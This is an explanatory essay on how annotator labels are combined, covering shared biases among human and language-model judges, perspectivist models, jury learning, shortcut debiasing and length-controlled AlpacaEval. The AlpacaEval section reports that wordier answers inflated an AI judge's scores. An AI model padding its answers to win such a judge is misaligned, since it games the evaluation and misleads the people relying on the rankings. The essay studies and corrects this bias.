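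### When annotators share a bias

More data does not help if the annotators' mistakes aren't independent. In the earlier example, one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. If those two share a bias and agree with each other 90% of the time, the same equation estimates the reliable annotator's accuracy at 59% and the biased pair's at 95%. The algorithm counts agreement caused by their shared bias as evidence of accuracy, so it will choose their label whenever they agree.

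Language models often share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the correlation between the models' errors, which averaged 0.391, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

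$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time. With the same error rates but independent mistakes, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's model did slightly worse, at 70.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, as the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

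Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people share mistakes too, though less than these models did.

A developer can try to model the shared mistakes. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan estimated which judges tend to vote together and let the pattern differ between toxic and harmless comments. With six language models judging toxicity, a majority vote was 69% accurate, a weighted vote that treated the judges as independent was 72% accurate, and their method was 79% accurate. Given this result, Kohli seems too pessimistic in doubting that any way of combining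 votes could overcome correlated errors. *CARE* (2026) similarly models hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as the length or style of a text.

A method that uses only the annotators' votes cannot find a bias that affects every annotator in the same way. If all the annotators flag friendly African American English exactly as they flag abuse, their votes don't distinguish the two. Ahn acknowledges that combined ratings inherit any bias that all the judges share.

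Human annotators from one country may share biases of this kind. For *Socio-Economic Diversity in Human Annotations*, Fan, Barlas and colleagues (2022) had people in the US annotate videos of hand-washing in richer and poorer households around the world. According to *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023), videos from Africa received more negative annotations than those from Asia, and videos of higher-income families received more positive and more descriptive ones. Part of the difference could be accurate, since some homes have better washing facilities. But if American annotators tend to share a negative view of poorer homes, a model of their individual errors will treat that view as the truth.

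A more varied group of annotators can make a bias visible. Demartini and colleagues describe a study by La Barbera and colleagues in which Republican annotators rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than Democratic annotators did. Comparing the two groups shows this difference, which would be hidden if every annotator were Republican.

Adding a machine to a group of human annotators may not provide an independent view. Pratama, Fan and Demartini (2024), in *Perception of Visual Content*, compared human tags with machine-generated annotations for 1,886 photographs of daily life around the world, and found that the two were consistent across regions. The captioning model was trained on captions written by people, so its agreement with human annotators is weak evidence that either is right.

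### Bias from the instructions

Shared instructions can give annotators the same bias even when they have nothing else in common. In the invented tweet dataset, everyone followed a rule to mark slurs as abusive. Examples in the instructions can have a similar effect without stating a rule. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found this in 14 language-understanding benchmarks in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, though the workers were writing test questions, not labelling them.

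On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one benchmark meant to test common sense about how long events last, all three examples contained "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions, although people can ask about duration in many other ways. When Parmar and colleagues repeated the task for two benchmarks without giving examples, the patterns became much rarer, which is good evidence that the examples had caused them.

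These patterns also made models look better than they were. A model trained on the full datasets scored about 7% lower on questions without the pattern, and a larger model about 3% lower.

Labelling tasks have similar problems. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) warns that instructions can prime annotators for or against certain content, and that the timing of information can give it too much influence. The teaching slides *AAPOR short course 2026* cite research by Beck and colleagues showing that an annotator's judgment can also shift towards or away from the previous item. The slides recommend giving each annotator a different random order. Annotators who see the same order may all make the same mistake on the same comment. Random orders spread these mistakes across different comments, so combining the labels can reduce them.

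Randomising doesn't help with the instructions, because every annotator needs to know what to label. A developer could test two versions of the instructions on separate groups, or compare some of the labels with a sample that experts have checked.

### When the dissenter is right

An annotator can also disagree with the others for a good reason. Suppose nine annotators mark the same 100 tweets as abusive. A tenth, the only one who speaks African American English, marks 25 of them as harmless because they are friendly jokes. Dawid and Skene's model will estimate that the tenth annotator misses about a quarter of all abuse. Carelessness could have produced the same votes, so the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

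Having one error table per person makes this worse. The tenth annotator may be the best judge of tweets in the dialect and average on everything else, but a single table can't record that difference. Their vote to clear a tweet therefore loses weight even on the tweets they understand best.

*Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017), on emotional responses to images, already acknowledged that a reliable minority with its own consistent view "may be absorbed into the spammer group". *NUTMEG* (2025) measured this effect in a simulation where two groups of annotators sometimes disagreed sincerely. MACE's competence scores correlated at only 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own true label. MACE's scores were about equally unreliable for both groups, so a developer could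 wrongly conclude that the annotators in general were poor.

The harm is greater if the developer uses the scores to exclude annotators. MACE's designers meant it to weight every annotator, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) points out that other researchers have used its scores to remove supposed spammers from datasets. If the tenth annotator is removed, the remaining labels will be unanimous, and later users won't see that anyone disagreed.

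For subjective tasks such as labelling hate speech, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving annotators from minority groups higher quality scores. This could protect the tenth annotator's judgment, but the developer would have to decide before looking at any labels whose opinion deserves more weight, which the error rates were supposed to make unnecessary.

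## What if annotators' disagreements are kept rather than settled?

Dawid and Skene's model treats every disagreement between annotators as an error by at least one of them. Perspectivism keeps their differing labels as information instead of reducing them to one gold label. Developers who take this approach train a model to predict how people will divide over a comment, or how a particular annotator would label it.

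One argument for perspectivism is that disagreements often follow a pattern. For example, La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020) found in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* that crowd workers tended to rate their own party's politicians as more truthful. According to Demartini and colleagues, the gap between the two parties' voters appeared whether expert fact-checkers had rated a statement true, false or something in between. An average of all the scores would depend on how many workers from each party the researchers happened to recruit, and nobody could tell this from the average alone.

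Truthfulness is an awkward example for perspectivists, though, because a claim about last year's unemployment rate is true or false whoever reads it. La Barbera and colleagues found that workers tended to trust content that matched their beliefs "even if experts have marked it as false". *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* likewise found that people more readily believed statements that suited their politics, whether or not they were true. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) reports that looking for or reading evidence reduced workers' partisan bias, so at least some of the disagreement was error that people could correct. For factual claims, the main reason to keep the individual labels is to detect the bias. The argument for keeping them as legitimate opinions is stronger for questions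 like whether a joke is abusive.

### What a single label loses

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. If "slightly toxic" or worse counts as toxic, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. The paper also cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against gold labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 when the researchers took account of the annotators whom the majority had outvoted.

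Some outvoted annotators know more about the subject than the majority. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) mentions a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Few such people work on crowdsourcing platforms, so the majority will usually outvote them.

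Majority voting can also add noise that no annotator is responsible for. Suppose half of all annotators always consider a certain phrase abusive and the other half never do. If three random annotators label each comment, the gold label for a comment containing the phrase is equally likely to be "abusive" or "harmless". A classifier's training data would then include some comments marked abusive for the phrase and others with the same phrase marked harmless, even though every annotator was consistent.

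### Training on the split

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels. If three of five annotators call a comment abusive, its soft label is 60% abusive and 40% harmless. Developers typically train classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy, which works with either kind of label:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log q(y)$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of annotators who chose label *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the probability the model gives it. With a gold label, *p* is 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other. A model that gives abuse a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the losses are 0.98 and 0.67, and the loss is lowest at 60%.

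Soft labels take almost no extra work if the developer has kept the individual votes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that Fornaciari and colleagues improved a model by having it predict soft labels alongside gold ones, even when the task was identifying nouns and verbs, where opinion matters much less.

However, with three annotators per comment, the share who chose "abusive" can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is a crude estimate of what a whole population thinks. A soft label also records how many people objected to a comment but not which people. Suppose 40% of annotators call each of two comments abusive. That 40% might be a random mix of people for one comment, and nearly all the annotators from the group being insulted for the other. A platform may want to treat these comments differently, but it can't tell them apart by their soft labels.

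### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept track of who chose what by giving each annotator a separate output. A shared language model, BERT, turns a comment into a list of 768 numbers, and a small extra layer for each annotator converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training minimises the total error over all the labels that exist:

$$\min \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

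*A*ᵢ is the set of people who labelled comment *i*, *y*ᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s label, *p*ⱼ is the prediction for that annotator, and ℓ measures the error. The shared part of the model learns from everyone's labels, while each annotator's layer learns only from that annotator's labels. The model keeps these layers after training, unlike networks that assume one true label, which discard their extra layers. It can therefore predict how each annotator would label a new comment.

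The researchers tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. To compare it with a classifier trained on gold labels, they took a majority vote of the 18 predictions. The majority vote had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the ordinary classifier. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags). The majority vote had higher precision (59% compared with 50%) but lower recall (60% compared with 69%), so a platform mainly concerned about missing hate speech might prefer the ordinary classifier.

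More usefully, the spread of the predictions helps to identify mistakes. The researchers measured it by multiplying the share of outputs predicting "hateful" by the share predicting "not hateful", which gives 0 if all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The spread averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send posts with a high spread to human moderators. The spread also matched real annotators' disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's confidence did.

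The design needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts with 82 annotators, it beat the ordinary classifier for only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion, so their layers had no positive examples of it to learn from. Without the 29 people who had contributed fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Removing those annotators also removes their perspectives, which the design is meant to preserve.

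Researchers have since found ways to share more information between annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. It reports better results than majority voting or modelling everyone separately, with less training. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes models that represent each annotator as a list of numbers, much as a word embedding represents a word. People who label alike get similar lists, so the model can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. One recent method generates a small set of adjustments to a language model for each annotator, so they don't all have to be stored. Another, called a mixture of experts, combines several specialised networks according to an annotator's demographics.

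According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful methods use partial pooling, which supplements sparse data on one annotator with data from similar annotators, much as multilevel regression did in the Xbox poll. They also note that few models represent the instructions or the labelling interface, although both affect how much people disagree.

### Choosing a jury

A platform that can predict every annotator's opinion still has to decide whether to remove a comment. In Gordon and colleagues' system, called jury learning, the person deploying the classifier chooses whose predicted opinions count. It works in four steps:

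1. The deployer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation, or by naming individual annotators.
2. A model similar to those that recommend films predicts how toxic each annotator in the dataset would find the comment, from 0 to 4. It uses the text, the annotator's groups and the annotator's own past labels.
3. The system randomly draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted scores in each.
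4. The median of those averages is the verdict. In Gordon and colleagues' tests, a score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

Take a friendly greeting that contains a slur. Suppose the dataset records which annotators speak African American English, and the model predicts that they would give the comment 0.5 on average, compared with 1.4 for everyone else. Here is what two juries would decide, ignoring random variation between draws:

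| | First jury | Second jury |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for speakers of the dialect | 2 | 8 |
| Seats for other annotators | 10 | 4 |
| Average score | (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.4) / 12 = 1.25 | (8 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.4) / 12 = 0.8 |
| Verdict | Toxic | Not toxic |

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. For the first jury, that means giving four more seats to speakers of the dialect, which lowers the average to 0.95. A moderator can then see how much the verdict depends on who is judging. The deployer can vary the jury by subject too, for example by reserving four seats for women when a comment is about women's rights.

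Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual labelling habits had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from modelling those individual habits.

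The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. On average, 13.6% of a jury's decisions differed from the standard classifier's, mostly on comments that had divided the original annotators more than usual. Some of those differences may be due to the different model rather than the moderators' choices, because the researchers didn't compare these juries with one that matched the original annotators.

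### A competition in predicting disagreement

*LeWiDi* ("Learning With Disagreements") is a series of competitions that tests such methods on common datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which had four datasets and entries from 15 teams. In the first of two tasks, systems had to predict the soft label for each item. In the sarcasm dataset, for example, four people rated the sarcasm of the reply "hi" to "hi!" at 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6, so the correct soft label is 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. In the second task, systems had to predict each annotator's rating.

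The table shows the errors on the second task. For the irony and inference datasets, the error is based on the share of labels a system got wrong, and for the other two it is the average distance from the correct rating, as a fraction of the scale.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Lowest error | Error from always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
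| Sarcasm in replies | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, the overall winner got about 29 of every 100 labels wrong, compared with 32 for a simple guess that ignored both the text and the annotator. No other team did significantly better than the guess. On sarcasm, the winner's predictions were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the guess. The much better results on the last two datasets came from a smaller model. They are a poor guide to what a platform could expect, because the same four people had labelled everything and written explanations of their labels, which the best systems used.

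The winning system, by Sorensen and Choi, was a large language model that they first trained on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators disagreed. To predict someone's label, they put as many of that person's past labels as possible into the prompt. These examples made a large difference on every dataset, while adding the person's demographics had a negligible effect. The runners-up, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), also showed a language model examples of each annotator's labels. They combined the individual predictions into soft labels, which were also competitive on the first task. Demographics did help some smaller models, and one team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions the most.

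Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well systems predict the labels of new annotators. Jury learning doesn't need to do this, since its jurors all come from the dataset. But a platform that wants to predict how its own users would react to a comment has no past labels for most of them, and the methods that worked relied on past labels.

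### Who is hardest to predict?

Average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most to perspectivists, who want to represent people whom a majority vote ignores. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, examined this with 46 English-language datasets and 15 algorithms, including a version of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' design. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of other annotators who rated the same text differently, averaged over all the texts that the person rated. They also calculated each person's sparsity, the share of texts that the person had not rated. Then they fitted an equation to the prediction errors:

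$$\text{error} = \alpha + 0.025\,D + 0.001\,S + \gamma\,C$$

*D* is disagreement and *S* is sparsity, both measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. α is the usual error for that algorithm on that dataset, and *C* adjusts for how many of the person's labels were in the test data. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range.

People who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. The 95% confidence interval for the disagreement coefficient runs from 0.016 to 0.033, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For yes-or-no labels and predictions, a coefficient of 0.025 means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels for each standard deviation of disagreement. The effect is modest, but it appeared whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out. The coefficient for sparsity was not significantly different from zero.

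Part of the explanation may be harmless, because people who click at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm could predict their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. But algorithms also use other people's labels to fill the gaps in one person's, which works best for people with common opinions. The study didn't measure whether the dissenters were consistent, so it can't separate these explanations.

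If the second explanation is even partly right, it is a serious problem for jury learning. In the greeting example, dialect speakers would rate the comment 0.5. Suppose the model has learned too much from everyone else and predicts that they would rate it 1.0. The second jury's average becomes (8 × 1.0 + 4 × 1.4) / 12, or 1.13, and the verdict changes to "toxic". The platform could truthfully say that dialect speakers held eight of the twelve seats, even though they would not have cast the votes it attributed to them.

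Predicting dissenters imperfectly may still be better than ignoring them. Gordon and colleagues' model had a slightly above-average error for Black annotators, but the standard classifier's error was far higher. However, a group's average can hide large errors for members who disagree with the rest of the group, and Lowmanstone and colleagues' result concerns those members.

The number of labels made no clear difference, which Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge is surprising. This seems to conflict with the trouble that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had with annotators who contributed little, but the results may be compatible because several of the 15 algorithms rely heavily on other people's ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who value their privacy could share fewer ratings without getting worse predictions. However, they compared people who had given different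 numbers of labels and didn't test the effect of removing someone's labels.

They also advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably improve the scores, but for a question like what counts as abuse, it could do so by instructing dissenters to label like everyone else. The study didn't include language models prompted with a person's past labels, the method that won the 2025 competition, so it's unclear whether they have the same weakness.

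### Mistake or opinion?

Keeping every label means keeping careless ones too. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation by asking annotators to reconsider. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether the justification for each of the 1,933 labels made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own justification.

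In one pair of sentences, the first said that the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the second sentence followed from the first, another that it contradicted the first, and two that it did neither. In the second round, the first two annotators rejected their own answers, leaving only "neither". A soft label made from the original votes would have included both mistakes as if they were valid interpretations.

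The annotators upheld 88.6% of their justified labels, but 37.6% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that their own annotators upheld, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that a majority of the other annotators accepted. After annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so much of the disagreement was real. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds of judgments in the same data to distinguish an item's difficulty from lasting differences between annotators.

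Asking annotators to reconsider their labels is an imperfect way to separate mistakes from legitimate opinions. The annotators saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have given in to the majority rather than discovered a mistake. Reconsidering also catches careless mistakes better than prejudice. Someone who marks harmless African American English as abusive may stand by the label a month later, and by this definition it would count as a legitimate opinion. Accepting only labels that most of the other annotators approve would remove that one if the others were less prejudiced, but it would also remove the objection of a lone annotator who understood the dialect.

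The procedure also takes a lot of time. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors instead. GPT-4 did better than the specialised methods, but not as well as people.

### Stereotypes, privacy and cost

Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to assume that what is true of a group is true of each member. This can happen when a model has few labels from someone and their opinion is predicted from their age, race or gender instead. Xu and Jurgens warn that models with little data about a group can rely on stereotypes about it, and so misrepresent the people they were supposed to include. They similarly criticize asking a language model to answer as, say, an elderly conservative woman. In the research they cite, such descriptions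 accounted for only a small part of the variation in people's labels.

Jury learning partly avoids this problem by predicting individuals' judgments and showing the deployer how much members of a group differ. But the deployer may still think of the seats in terms of groups. Someone who reserves a seat for a woman probably expects a particular kind of opinion, and the twelve predicted jurors can give a misleading impression of what women think.

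Annotators' past labels predict their judgments better than their demographics do, at least for large language models, but collecting those labels raises privacy concerns. A jury on comments about gay people might need to include gay annotators, which requires a record of annotators' sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could recover such details by attacking the model or by matching the dataset with other records. Removing the demographics would not fully solve this, because hundreds of judgments about political or religious comments may alone reveal a person's views. Gordon and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the risk before they start.

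Training time is a minor concern. In the hate speech experiment, training took 22.3 minutes with separate outputs and 20.5 without them, whereas training a complete model for each annotator took 158.4. The main expense is people, because the developer needs enough labels from each annotator to learn that person's habits and has to recruit the people whose views were missing. Neither reweighting the annotator pool nor any of these models supplies new opinions, so a jury can't include a speaker of a dialect if none of the annotators speak it.

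### Somebody still has to decide

Even when a model predicts several opinions about a comment, a platform must still decide whether to remove it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe their method as delaying the combination of labels until the final stage, which is useful because platforms that want to combine them differently can use the same trained model. But in their main experiment they combined the predictions by majority vote, which can exclude the same minority views that an ordinary gold label would have left out.

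Jury learning makes the choice of jurors explicit, but a deployer can still choose badly. Gordon and colleagues point out that if a practitioner selects racist jurors, the model will be racist. A platform could also try juries until it found one that gave the verdicts it wanted, then blame the jury for unpopular decisions. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation deploying the model remains responsible. They propose that it publish the composition of its juries and let the public test alternatives, so that people could object to a jury much as lawyers in US courts can object to the removal of jurors on improper grounds.

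Standard fairness tests don't determine who should be on the jury. Xu and Jurgens found that most evaluations of perspectivist models report how accuracy differs between groups but don't include a standard for what difference would be fair. Even if a model predicted every annotator perfectly, and so was equally accurate for every group, the platform would still have to decide whether speakers of a dialect should have two seats or eight when the comment is in their dialect.

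Research on human juries suggests that people care about the procedure as well as the members. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* found that US Republicans, Democrats and independents all regarded expert panels as more legitimate than basic panels of ordinary people, though the gap was smaller among Republicans. Making the lay panels larger, requiring qualifications and letting members discuss the case all increased their perceived legitimacy. A platform can easily add predicted jurors, but they cannot discuss a case or revise their judgments after hearing from someone who understands a joke they missed.

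## Can a known bias be modelled separately and subtracted?

A developer who knows about a bias before training begins, such as the link between identity words and toxicity in CivilComments, could rebalance the data. The developer could also leave the data as it is, estimate how much of the result comes from the bias, and subtract that part. Researchers have done this when training models, ranking them, and using them to count things.

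### Training around a shortcut

Much of the research on training uses sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. Many shared words between the two sentences are a good clue that the second follows from the first. Models that learn this clue tend to accept that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS test set consists of pairs like this, in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

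Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, discouraged models from using a known shortcut in three steps:

1. Train a weak "bias-only" model that can see nothing but the shortcut. For the sentence pairs, its inputs describe only how far the words overlap.
2. Train the main model on the full text. For each example, multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer, rescale them to add up to 1, and measure the error of the result. Only the main model changes during this step.
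3. Throw the bias-only model away and use the main model alone.

If *p*(*c*) is the main model's probability for answer *c* and *b*(*c*) is the bias-only model's, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{p(c)\,b(c)}{\sum_k p(k)\,b(k)}$$

Suppose there are two possible answers and the main model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. The size of the correction it receives depends on how far the combined probability falls short of 1:

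| Bias-only model's probability for the correct answer | Combined probability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the shortcut already gives the right answer, so the main model has little left to learn. In the last row, the shortcut favours the wrong answer, and the main model gets a correction about 12 times as large. Over many examples, the main model learns mostly from cases that the shortcut doesn't predict correctly.

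He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at the same method independently in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They note that the shortcut often can't be deleted from the text, because the overlapping words also carry the sentences' meaning. With their method, the main model still receives every word. A comment classifier trained this way could still use identity words to understand an insult, but would be less likely to treat them as abusive in themselves.

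Clark and colleagues could leave the base rate of each answer out of their calculation, but a developer trying to detect something rare, such as abuse, would have to include it. Otherwise, the main model would flag too many comments when used alone.

### What the models gained and lost

Clark and colleagues tested the method on data where the shortcut stops working. In one set of questions about pictures, for example, "tennis" is the commonest answer to "What sport...?" in the training data, but "skiing" is the commonest in the test. The table gives scores out of 100 for their most elaborate version:

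| Task | Shortcut | Shifted test, normal training | Shifted test, with bias-only model | Ordinary test, normal training | Ordinary test, with bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (HANS) | Shared words | 62.4 | 66.2 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Questions about pictures | First words of the question | 39.2 | 52.1 | – | – |
| Reading a passage with a misleading sentence added | Choosing the sentence most like the question | 42.5 | 51.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
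| Trivia about places, after training without any | Kind of name in the text | 41.2 | 47.8 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

Scores on the ordinary tests fell because the shortcut works on those tests. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which test is more like the data the model will be used on.

These gains are probably somewhat larger than a developer would get in practice. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in the elaborate version by looking at results on the shifted tests, which a developer who doesn't know how the data will shift can't do. Simple multiplication has no such setting. It gained 4.6 points on the reading task, compared with 9.3 for the elaborate version, and less than one point on the picture questions, compared with nearly 13, though it did slightly better on HANS.

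Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent once the answer is known. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding an artificial clue to each sentence pair, plus a mark that revealed when the clue was random. In those random cases, the main model learned to underestimate the answer the clue indicated, giving it an average probability of 22.5% when a third would have been right. The elaborate version solves this problem by letting the main model choose, for each example, how much weight the bias-only model gets. However, the main model can then set the weight to zero and learn the shortcut after all, so the extra setting controls a penalty for doing so.

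A simpler use of the bias-only model is to give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. This method scored highest on HANS, with 69.2, but it needs some examples where the shortcut fails badly. When the artificial clue only ruled out one of the three possible answers, the bias-only model gave the correct answer a probability of about 50% almost every time, so nearly all the weights were equal. Weighting then reached 70.4% accuracy on the shifted test, compared with 77.3% for multiplication.

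He and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy also depends on the main model. With a bias-only model designed around word overlap, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. On HANS pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, its F1 score for recognising that one sentence does not follow from the other rose from 7.8 to 70.9. A much simpler model, which compares the sentences' words without regard to their order, fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MultiNLI because it had little besides word overlap to rely on.

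### If the shortcut is only half known

A developer may suspect where a shortcut is without knowing what it is. An experiment by He and colleagues imitated this by adding the name of the correct answer to the start of the second sentence in most training examples, and a random answer in the test examples. They showed their bias-only model the whole second sentence, so they used only rough knowledge of where the shortcut was. When 90% of the training examples named the correct answer, accuracy dropped by about 20% with normal training and by no more than about 5% with training that used the bias-only model.

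When every training example contained the bias, neither approach did better than guessing, because the bias-only model was always right and left the main model nothing to learn. The invented tweet dataset has this problem. Its annotators followed an instruction to mark every tweet containing a slur as abusive, so a bias-only model that looks for slurs would predict all those labels correctly. The main model could never learn which slurs are friendly, since no label records it.

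A bias-only model that is too powerful also does harm. He and colleagues tried one that sees all the words in both sentences but not their order. Words alone convey a lot of meaning, so subtracting this model's predictions removed real knowledge along with the bias. On an easier dataset of sentence pairs, the simple model's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 62.6%, and even BERT's fell by six points.

If the bias-only model captures the wrong shortcut, the main model may still learn the shortcut it was meant to avoid. A bias-only model that saw only the second sentence could not measure overlap between the two sentences, and using it raised the simple model's F1 score on the doctor-and-lawyer pairs only from 0.5 to 1.7. Using one designed around overlap raised the score to 27.1. BERT improved a lot with either, for reasons that aren't clear. Researchers also can't build a bias-only model for a shortcut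 they haven't thought of.

Researchers still use the idea with newer models. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) trains a bias model for questions about videos. The bias model's training questions are about what would have happened without some object, such as a yellow ball, but they can be answered by watching the original video. *C2PO* (2025) has a language model write out the reasoning a biased model would follow, from premises like "Assume doctors are male", and uses the results in preference training. Both methods still require someone to specify the shortcut first.

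### Rankings that reward long answers

A bias that is easy to measure can be included directly in an equation. One example is the preference for long answers in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark with 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answer with a reference answer, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the AlpacaEval score was easy to manipulate. The model that wrote the reference answers should score 50% against itself, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. AlpacaEval's designers had not corrected for length because people in their data, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers, but developers could exploit the judge's preference by making their models wordier.

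The remedy is a regression that splits each result into three parts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \text{instruction}\right)$$

The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), turns any number *t* into a probability. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. φ is the strength of the length effect, and the last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and recalculated the score to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were the same length.

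The concise and detailed versions of the reference model now scored 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4 model with short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. A version of Mistral whose answers were more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models compared, the improvement could be due to chance. The Arena had no length control at the time, so the result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were even more biased towards length than the public's votes.

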